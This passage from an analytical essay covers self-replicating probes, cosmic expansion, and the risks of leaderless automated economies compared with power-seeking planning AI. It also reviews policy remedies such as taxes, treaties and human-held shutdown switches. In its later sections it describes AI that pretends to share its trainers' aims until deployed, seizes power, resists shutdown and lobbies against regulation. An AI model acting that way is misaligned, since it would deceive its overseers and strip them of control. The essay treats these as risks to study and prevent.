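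The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist William Newman replied in 1983 with a warning, summarised in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), that unconstrained probes could become a dangerous infection of the Galaxy, so advanced civilisations might avoid creating them. Sagan and Newman also thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves soon after inventing weapons capable of it, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to spread. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reports their suggestion that some civilisations might have built machines to hunt the probes of others.

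This reply works only if almost every civilisation is prudent. Suppose 1,000 civilisations had the means to launch a probe, and each had a 99% chance of never doing so. The chance that none of them did would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Kipping mentions that Wright and colleagues coined the term "monocultural fallacy" in 2014 for explanations that require everyone to behave alike.

One civilisation could enforce restraint on the others if it got everywhere first. But *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) points out that this would require "police probes" across most of the universe, so the civilisation would have to spread self-copying machines itself. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) argues that caution could even favour building probes, because a civilisation that doesn't know what others intend has a reason to scout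 as widely as it can. Ellery considers self-copying probes the most efficient way to do this quietly.

### Reaching other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated what it would take to send probes to every galaxy still reachable. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task.

Robots would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and put mirrors into orbit around the Sun. The mirrors would send back power for more mining. If turning rock into working mirrors takes five years, the robots would use up Mercury in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

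The mirrors would then power launchers that fire the probes, so each probe would need fuel only for stopping. In the main calculation, the part of the probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. A fission-powered probe would have to weigh 35 tonnes at launch to bring those 30 grams to a stop from half the speed of light. The launch times below assume that the launchers receive all of the mirrors' power.

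| How the probe stops | Speed, as share of light speed | Launch mass with a 30 g replicator | Galaxies in reach | Time to launch all, 30 g replicator | Time to launch all, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
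| Expansion of the universe alone | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The 30-gram figure seems far too optimistic. It comes from a comparison with acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. But an acorn grows in soil and air that other organisms have helped to make, and an oak can't refine metal or build a launcher. NASA's lunar factory would have weighed over three million times as much as the 30-gram replicator. The 500-tonne figure, based on a probe that Freitas designed in 1980, is more cautious. Even at that mass, the launches take at most about 11,000 years, which is short compared with a journey lasting up to billions of years.

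Armstrong and Sandberg think their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust are the most vulnerable. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of dust weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram would hit a probe with the energy of an exploding grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes must be launched for one to reach the most distant galaxies. That number rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would require about 700 trillion probes. The probes' machinery would also have to work after lying inert for the whole flight, which nobody can test.

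Enthusiasts might launch self-copying probes to settle the universe, persecuted groups to escape, and governments to get there before their rivals. Even if the system has no aims of its own, someone has to want this only once. After the first launch, the probes would reach nearly every star in range within two or three rounds of copying, even if the civilisation that sent them had changed its mind or died out.

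### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models competition among many colonies. Colonists send "seeds" to "oases", such as stars, build industry there, and send out more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis.

For example, suppose seeds travel ten light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and a colony's industry must grow 240-fold before it can launch its own seeds. One kind of colonist reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year, so it is ready after 30 years. Another kind uses half of its surplus for other things, grows by 10% a year, and needs about 57 years. The first kind therefore advances ten light-years every 50 years, and the second every 77. After 10,000 years the first kind has gone 2,000 light-years. The second could have gone about 1,300 in that time, but the first has already taken every star on its way. As with selection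 among factories, this can happen without either kind intending it or feeling anything.

Hanson shows that at a stable frontier, only one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives on average to found a new colony, because competition uses up any surplus. If two survived, colonists there could pull ahead by launching a little earlier or flying a little further and accepting higher losses. Colonists would also devote a great deal of resources to making seeds tougher. If only one in a trillion survives a flight, halving the danger along the way raises the odds to one in a million, because the chance of surviving becomes the square root of what it was.

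Colonists who fell behind would still have the preferences that the frontier selected for, so they would hurry after it instead of settling down. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The colonists would use whatever supports fast growth and ignore projects that are slow to yield benefits, such as taking a star apart. They would leave behind a large, quiet region with a lot of unused material.

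This result assumes that nobody can reserve a star before landing on it, which seems realistic when the claimants travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. It also assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, and that no central authority decides how they expand. Technology must have stopped improving, so that nobody overtakes the front with a better ship, and the process must have gone on for enough generations for selection to work.

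Armstrong and Sandberg dispute the assumption about generations. Their probes fly straight to their destinations, so only one or two rounds of copying separate the most distant colonies from the original civilisation. Long flights also mean that thrift gains little. On a journey of ten million light-years at half the speed of light, a colonist who is ready 27 years sooner saves only those 27 years out of 20 million. But *Space races* notes that their plan is not optimised for speed, and that competition might change it. A probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light would finish the same journey 7.5 million years earlier, so rivals might spend their resources on faster probes instead of faster growth.

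In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. That era would have to come early, because nobody can recall or catch seeds from rival groups once they are travelling at high speed. There might be a second chance in the interior, behind the first wave, because Hanson's 1998 model allows a slower wave with different preferences to use what the first one left. At any given time, a second wave from the same origin moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would have reached about half the volume.

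### Whether probes would change on the way

A wave of probes that advanced ten light-years at a time would need about 10,000 generations to cross the Milky Way, compared with two or three for Armstrong and Sandberg's probes. The number of copies would be similar, since both plans need at least one probe for each of the Galaxy's roughly 250 billion stars. If one copy in a billion had a workable change that error correction missed, about 250 altered probes would appear under either plan.

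How far an altered probe can spread depends on how many stars are still unclaimed. In the long-range plan, which has few generations, nearly every star already has a probe on the way, so a variant that copies itself faster has nowhere to send its copies unless it can take stars from other probes. In the slow wave, a variant that appears early and near the frontier has thousands of generations to outcompete the original design. Long-range expansion therefore protects the original design even if copying is imperfect, and better error correction could make variants too rare to matter in either plan.

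Long generations and isolation also affect how well probes could preserve their designs. Freitas's probe would take 500 years to copy itself, while a message between stars ten light-years apart takes ten years, so neighbouring probes could easily compare their instructions and correct one another's errors. But an update would take about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so probes that learned from experience would gradually diverge between regions. Probes with fixed instructions would avoid this, but they would be as vulnerable to surprises as fixed factories.

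Some writers have hoped that mutation would limit the probes by turning some of them into predators, which would break up other probes for parts. In 2019 the astronomer Duncan Forgan tested this idea with equations that biologists use for predators and prey. In their simplest form they are

d*N*/d*t* = *rN* − *aNP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baNP* − *mP*

*N* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators. Prey multiply at the rate *r*, each predator catches a share *a* of them every year, each catch supplies enough parts for *b* new predators, and predators fail at the rate *m*. The two populations rise and fall around *N* = *m*/(*ab*) and *P* = *r*/*a*.

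Suppose prey in some region grow by 2% a year, each predator catches a millionth of them a year, ten catches make one new predator, and 1% of predators fail each year. The region then contains about 100,000 prey and 20,000 predators on average. If predators caught too many prey, they would run short of parts, their numbers would fall, and the prey would recover. Kipping reports Forgan's conclusion that predators generally don't reduce the probe population by much. Predators would also be self-copying machines, so even a galaxy where they were common would be far from empty.

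### What the absence of visible expansion tells us

Astronomers have found no sign of large-scale industry around other stars. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, in which surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. Ellery reports that searches for heat from structures enclosing whole stars have found nothing, and that nobody has seen a galaxy full of such structures.

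Kipping calculated how rare expanding machines would have to be for much of the universe to remain untouched. In his model, each galaxy has a small, constant chance of producing a self-spreading "infection", which then travels outwards at a fixed speed through the expanding universe. If *X* is the average number of infections that would have started in a galaxy or reached it by now, the share of galaxies affected is

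*f* = 1 − e^(−*X*)

If infections travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could have started as early as 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half of the universe is affected today if about one galaxy in a million has produced one, which corresponds to an *X* of 0.69. If infections are ten times as common, *X* is 6.9 and the affected share is 99.9%. The volume an infection reaches depends on the cube of its speed, so infections that travel at nearly the speed of light need to start in only about one galaxy in a billion to affect half of the universe.

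Kipping deliberately leaves out of the model most of what might slow the machines down. Others have proposed that expansion is patchy. If many colonies never send out new ones, settlement can die out in some directions and leave large gaps, and we might live in one. Kipping thinks gaps better explain the absence of living settlers, who need habitable worlds, than the absence of machines, which are less selective.

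We couldn't have evolved in a region that machines had already converted, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence against such machines than it seems. Bostrom distrusts life's long record of progress for the same reason. Observations of distant regions are better evidence, provided the machines spread slowly enough for us to see them before they arrive. If machines started spreading from a billion light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light, the first light from their expansion would reach us about nine billion years before they did, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At 99% of the speed of light, we would have only about ten million years' warning.

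In 2021, Hanson and three colleagues described "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent others from arising there. They assume that intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps. If there are six such steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has about 2^6, or 64, times the chance of completing them. Most intelligent life should then appear much later than we did, on planets around small, long-lived stars. They explain our early arrival by supposing that grabby aliens will have filled the universe by then, leaving nowhere for latecomers to evolve. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe and expand so fast that we are unlikely to see them before they get close. We might meet them in 200 million to two billion years.

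The argument for grabby aliens assumes that human evolution depended on a series of improbable steps. Mills and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2025. They argued that these steps may have happened when they did because environmental conditions, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, had only then become suitable. If so, humans may not have appeared surprisingly early, and there is less need for grabby aliens to explain the timing.

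Expansion might also be hard to notice. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* proposes that machine industries could spread without building the enormous structures that astronomers look for. Ellery thinks that traces of asteroid mining by probes would be hard to distinguish from the results of natural processes. He suggests looking on the Moon, where a probe's nuclear reactors might have left unusual isotope ratios. Both proposals could hold only for machines that stop growing at a modest size, since an industry that kept growing at 20% a year would soon be impossible to miss.

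The absence of visible alien expansion suggests that few civilisations have spread quickly and conspicuously, but it doesn't explain why. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, self-copying probes may not work, or civilisations may show restraint or die out first. Some writers have proposed that advanced AI destroys them. That would explain the absence only if the AI also failed to spread, because machines that replaced their makers and kept growing would be just as visible. If there have been many civilisations, the empty sky is some evidence that runaway machine economies are not a common fate, but it doesn't count against economies that displace their makers and then break down at home. If we are the first civilisation in our part of the universe, it is almost no evidence about what our own machines could do.

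## How the risks differ from those of planning agents, and what could prevent them

If machines spread in a way that harmed people, people would try to stop them, and much would depend on whether the machines resisted. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes this point by comparing a planning AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A planner with the wrong aims would have reason to gain power over people and keep it, because power helps with almost any goal. Systems that don't seek power may also do great harm, but Carlsmith thinks they can do only as much as their existing power allows. With these systems, he also finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time.

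That is a good reason to worry less about a single runaway smelter, but a weaker reason to worry less about anything that grows. The steel loop's power grows by 20% a year without the loop seeking it. Carlsmith accepts in a footnote that pathogens, computer viruses and grey goo are closer comparisons than contamination, though they too lack the intelligence he is worried about.

The history of disease gives some support to both views. The smallpox virus couldn't prepare for a vaccination campaign, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. But the virus had killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. Bacteria can't foresee a new drug either, yet resistant staphylococci were common in hospitals within about a decade of penicillin becoming widely used. The few that happened to survive the drug had multiplied.

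The danger from planning agents is disputed. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that the classic arguments for this danger depend on a strong version of the claim that planners will seek power. A leading theorem used to support the claim defines power only as the ability to achieve many different goals, so even an agent that wanted only to help people could seek power in that sense.

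### Where planning makes a system more dangerous

A planner's main advantage is foresight, and most of its other advantages depend on it. A planner can prepare for countermeasures that nobody has tried yet. In the fastest version of the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, automated organisations give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from supporting regulation. Later, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories and agree to divide it into sectors, so people can't rely on a war between them to weaken them. The abandoned mines could do none of this. Selection might eventually produce trucks that could get past a roadblock, but only after many others had failed, and never if the fleet copied its designs without error.

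Deception by planners is also more dangerous. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes how a model might pretend to share its trainers' aims until they trusted and deployed it, and then seize power. Concealment doesn't require intention, though. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out that a selection process can favour systems that happen to hide abilities people would consider dangerous. Similarly, rice farmers spent centuries pulling up barnyard grass wherever they recognised it, and some of what survived now closely resembles young rice. But this disguise works only against the kind of inspection that produced it. A genetic test would expose the weed, whereas a planner could work out what a new test was meant to detect.

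In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It might bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy, long before he learned that he should have stopped it. A system without foresight repeats its mistakes until something outside it intervenes, which is one of the best reasons to think such systems would not last. A planning agent would notice the unsold bottles, but it would also repair whatever people did to stop it, and this ability to correct itself makes it the greater danger. It can do this without correcting its aims, which it usually has reason to protect.

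Nobody can deter the mines, because a threat works only on something that can anticipate it being carried out. For the same reason, the mines can't choose to threaten anyone. People might deter a planner from taking over a power station, but once it controlled the station, it could threaten to cut off a city's power. Planners therefore seem more dangerous in this respect too, except where people have built machines that retaliate automatically. Such machines can threaten without planning, and nobody can persuade them not to retaliate.

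The likely end state differs too. A network without foresight may spread, break down and leave survivors to rebuild. A planner that had won would work to stay in control, perhaps for as long as it had energy, which makes its victory worse because people would have less chance to recover. However, *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that both routes can leave people with formal authority but no real power. Competition can cause this without any misaligned act, and a single optimiser can cause it because human power to overrule it is an obstacle, whatever its goal. The paper concludes that the end state deserves more concern than the route. The route still matters for prevention, though, because people can offer a deal to a planner but not to a market.

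### Where having no one in charge is worse

The leaderless system is more dangerous than a planner when it comes to bargaining. A planner that wanted room for its computers might agree to use deserts and leave farmland alone if it expected to lose more by fighting. That deal would offer little protection once the planner was strong enough to break it safely, but the steel loop has nobody who could make even that deal. Each firm in it could make promises only for itself, and a firm that kept an expensive promise would lose business to the others.

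The difference between a planner and a market might decide whether people survive. Crops cover about 12% of the Earth's land, and a planner that cared about people even slightly could set that land aside for them and still have the rest. In a market without a rule reserving that land, each hectare goes to whoever pays most for it.

A leaderless system is likely to give more warning than a planning agent when it expands physically, because the growth is easy to see. A planner that expected resistance would have reason to look harmless until it could win. If an automated industry used 1% of the world's electricity and its use grew by 20% a year, it would take about 25 years to need as much as the whole world uses now. A slow loss of human influence is harder to notice, because people may mistake it for progress. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026)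 warns that small losses of control might go undetected until people have given up their authority. It suggests that forecasting methods might detect the trend earlier, once researchers have defined more clearly what to measure.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, AI's share of national income as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Nobody knows what level of any of these measures would leave people unable to recover their influence. Jedlička expects people to react long before they have such measurements. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it, and he argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly set off social conflict before the AI exists. Such conflict might halt a dangerous form of automation early, or it might do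 serious damage.

A planner would be harder to switch off than an isolated automated mine, because the mine would not resist. But an entire automated economy can be as hard to switch off as any planner, because people depend on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, but have no workable alternative. A city that got its food, water and medicine from automated firms could not shut them down without harming its residents.

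A machine economy run by planning programs would be harder to stop than the mines or a market of simple machines, because each firm's software could lobby against a tax and no program or person could agree to a settlement on behalf of all the firms. The economy might still collapse from mistakes that no firm had reason to prevent.

### Four bad outcomes

Critch and Krueger distinguish two ways people could lose the chance to prevent a disaster. A technology might be prepotent, meaning that people couldn't stop it even if they all agreed to. Or people might be able to stop it at every point but never do so. More powerful tools would help only in the first case, and better agreements mainly in the second.

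**Human extinction through lost resources** could happen only if machine industry could run without people, people failed to stop it, and it damaged something they need in every place they could live. Critch and Krueger think the last condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because people are fragile and machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. But a few thousand people in well-supplied refuges might keep the species alive.

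People could lose the chance to prevent extinction long before it happened, once the industry no longer needed anything they could withhold and could survive any attack they could make. Critch has become more pessimistic about this since 2021. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands over control to AI and dies out as a result, with the last deaths probably between 2040 and 2050. Like his earlier figures, this is a personal judgement.

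**Survival without influence** requires machines to replace people in work and government while someone or something keeps providing for those people, for example through shares or state payments. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside systems that they neither understand nor control. They also give a gentler example, the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence in modern states. *The Veto Variable* cites Alexis de Tocqueville's fear of a mild government that would provide everything for its citizens and keep them "in perpetual childhood".

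*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the loss as irreversible once people no longer have the knowledge, resources or organisation to take tasks back, even if the law still allows it. Some people might be content to live like this, but nobody would have to keep providing for them, so their comfort could end without them having a say.

**A permanent loss of opportunity** could occur even if people kept everything they now have. Bostrom would call this loss a disaster even if conscious beings survived. It would occur only if those beings would otherwise have reached the resources and used them better, and if the mindless system lasted long enough to get there first. On Earth, much of the loss might be reversible, because a later generation could convert the factories and reuse the metal. In space, it could become irreversible as soon as the first fast probes left, since nobody could recall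 them. Energy that a star has already radiated can't be recovered either.

The risk of **collapse after people have come to depend on the system** rests on the opposite assumption, that the system won't last. Everything that makes mindless systems seem less dangerous in the long run makes this outcome more likely. World cereal stocks equal about 30% of a year's use, so they would last less than four months if automated farms and their suppliers failed everywhere at once. Critch and Krueger add that people weakened by long reliance on machines might mismanage dangerous technologies left by earlier generations.

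Humanity could probably recover from such a collapse unless nearly everyone died. Recovery would be harder if the machines had used up the coal and oil that are easiest to reach. Metal would be less of a problem, because survivors could take it from the abandoned machines.

### Changing what selection rewards

Bostrom considers two ways of steering a population away from harmful forms of competition. One is to prevent harmful variants from arising, and the other is to change the conditions so that they no longer win. He argues that prevention alone would not be enough, partly because minds that learn and exchange modules would keep producing new variants. Even perfect prevention would come too late, because some people alive today would happily become uploads, copy themselves many times and give up leisure or outsource their thinking to get ahead. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove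 such people from the population. Prevention could still help against particular dangers, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

His preferred policy is to tax outsourcing and subsidise the conscious beings he calls eudaemonic agents. Outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get work done, and a tax, unlike a ban, would let it continue where it brought the greatest returns. The policy would only have to stop mindless systems from taking over the resources that eudaemonic agents live on. It wouldn't have to eliminate these systems, many of which would be useful.

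Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value conscious minds would pay for those minds' survival without a subsidy. Powerful rivals might steal from these people or influence the law in their own favour. Their values, or those of their descendants, might change. And if a million people want conscious minds to exist in the distant future, each can see that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else.

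A tax can work on a process with no one in charge, because it changes which firms grow regardless of who runs them. However, a country with such a tax can be outgrown by one without it. In the earlier example, the conscious population grows by 10% a year and the unconscious one by 20%. If they are equally rich, a government can keep them level by transferring 5% of the unconscious population's wealth to the conscious one each year, so that both grow by 15%. If a neighbouring country starts out equally rich but has only the unconscious kind and no such tax, it will be 70 times as rich as the first country after a century.

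Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could sustain such a policy. Otherwise selection would start again among countries, and those that protected eudaemonic agents would become less important or abandon the policy. If a civilisation spreads through space, he suggests giving all colonists a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on. The civilisation could postpone large-scale colonisation until it knew how to do this reliably.

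How strong this argument is depends on how much a country tries to protect. If the conscious population held only 1% of the wealth, the government could preserve that share by transferring 0.1% of everyone else's wealth to them each year. The country would grow by 19.9% a year, and its untaxed neighbour would be only about 9% richer after a century. A country could afford this much protection for a long time without a world government, provided its neighbour didn't attack it. But Bostrom hopes to save much more than 1%.

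### A singleton or a treaty

Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might increase other risks, especially the risk of a permanent, global tyranny. Past tyrannies have had foreign rivals and have depended on human soldiers. A world government with automated police would have neither limit, and its subjects would have nowhere to escape to. If it taxed the wrong things, it would do so everywhere. A misaligned planner would also need to capture only one government.

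Bostrom describes another way some conscious minds might gain lasting protection. In a war over resources, alliances would probably include both eudaemonic agents and others. If advanced minds could prove that they had permanently committed to one side, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate good terms with the eventual winners that would still hold after the war. He considers this a wasteful and dangerous detour, because the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

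His definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a moral code widespread enough to enforce itself. The dispute over whether the world needs a singleton is therefore partly about what the word means. A more practical question is whether several powers can bind themselves on one matter while remaining rivals on others.

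They have sometimes managed it, as with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It also restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty. This gave countries a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually did. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that affordable substitutes appeared. The potential gains from automation are much larger, and software is easier to hide than a chemical plant, so a treaty on automation would need inspections and penalties that outweighed the advantage of cheating. In the example of the two neighbours, the penalties would have to offset five percentage points of growth a year if the treaty protected half of all wealth, but only a tenth of a point if it protected 1%.

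Members of a treaty of this kind could still oppose one another or leave, so it would be less likely than a world government to become a permanent tyranny, but also less likely to last for centuries.

### Changing the rules of competition

Critch argues that making each AI system care about people and changing how firms interact are complementary, and that both are probably necessary. He regards the second as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which people pursuing their own interests produce a desired result. The five-second pause that ended the flash crash was a rule of this kind. It stopped every program at once, so nobody first had to find out which one was at fault.

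Some leaderless processes could also protect people. Critch favours a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for regulators to compete to find better ways to control AI, so that regulation keeps pace with the technology. He also recommends studying organisations that do hazardous work with very few accidents. Their safety comes from routines that continue when staff change.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates to represent them faithfully in dealings too fast for humans to follow. Delegates could help many parties reach an agreement, but a delegate that held back for its owner's long-term good might lose contracts to one that didn't.

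Critch acknowledges that nobody has worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in each industry, or what would convince firms that new rules were more cooperative. Someone would also have to apply the rules to every firm. A country that imposed such rules alone would face the same outside competition as one that adopted Bostrom's tax.

### Keeping ownership, shutdown and supply in human hands

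Recent proposals are more concrete, though most would need the same kind of international support. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) explains why testing AI models before release would not be enough. Because a gradual loss of control has no single culprit or defining event, much of the work has to come after release, in managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

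Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AI systems may own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) instead proposes "A-corps", legal entities through which AI agents would act, so that courts could hold someone or something liable. It considers the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate resources and hasten human disempowerment. It replies that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that some remedies will have to be political.

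Clear liability would help in an economy with no one in charge, because courts could act against each company separately. But an entity that could hold property for ever without paying anyone would have what Alexander's automated charity needed to outgrow its human rivals. A law could require every such company to have living human shareholders and to pay them a minimum share of its profits.

Owning the machines may not be enough to keep control of them. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which was rich and powerful at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

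Another proposal is to tax the tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI models process. *Position* (2026) urges governments to pass such a tax while they still depend on their citizens for revenue. It is right about the timing, but the tax would make governments more dependent on AI firms. Giving citizens a legal right to a direct payment could reduce this danger but not remove it. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, but since 2016 its politicians have often paid less than the original formula required. The tax would also miss some of the machines, since a steel loop run by simple controllers would process hardly any tokens.

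*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes keeping critical infrastructure under human jurisdiction, with people approving important actions and holding emergency switches. It would also reserve some areas of work for people. Yet it would run its AI agents on blockchains, shared records that many computers maintain and no single operator controls. An emergency switch depends on someone having control of the network, so the less control operators have, the less the switch can do. Ethereum's users, for example, reversed the theft from The DAO only after persuading most of the people running the network.

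An off switch is also of little use if people are afraid to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent backup systems, people who keep the necessary expertise, and tested procedures for changing over. For example, a city could run its waterworks by hand for a few days each year. Aviation has faced a small version of this problem, and in 2013 the American regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their skills.

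Backups have an advantage over taxes and treaties because a town or country can maintain its own without waiting for others to agree. They make collapse less deadly and the threat of shutdown more credible, whether or not anyone is in charge of the machines. But they cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a safeguard sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

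People could also try to keep control of something the machines can't do without. For instance, governments might license any plant that would let an automated industry make its own advanced chips, and keep existing plants under human management. This would work against mines with a fixed design, even though there is nobody to negotiate with. It would be less reliable against firms that plan, which would look for substitutes, or against governments that wanted a complete supply chain of their own. The people who made the chips might also hesitate to stop deliveries if they ate food grown by the machines.
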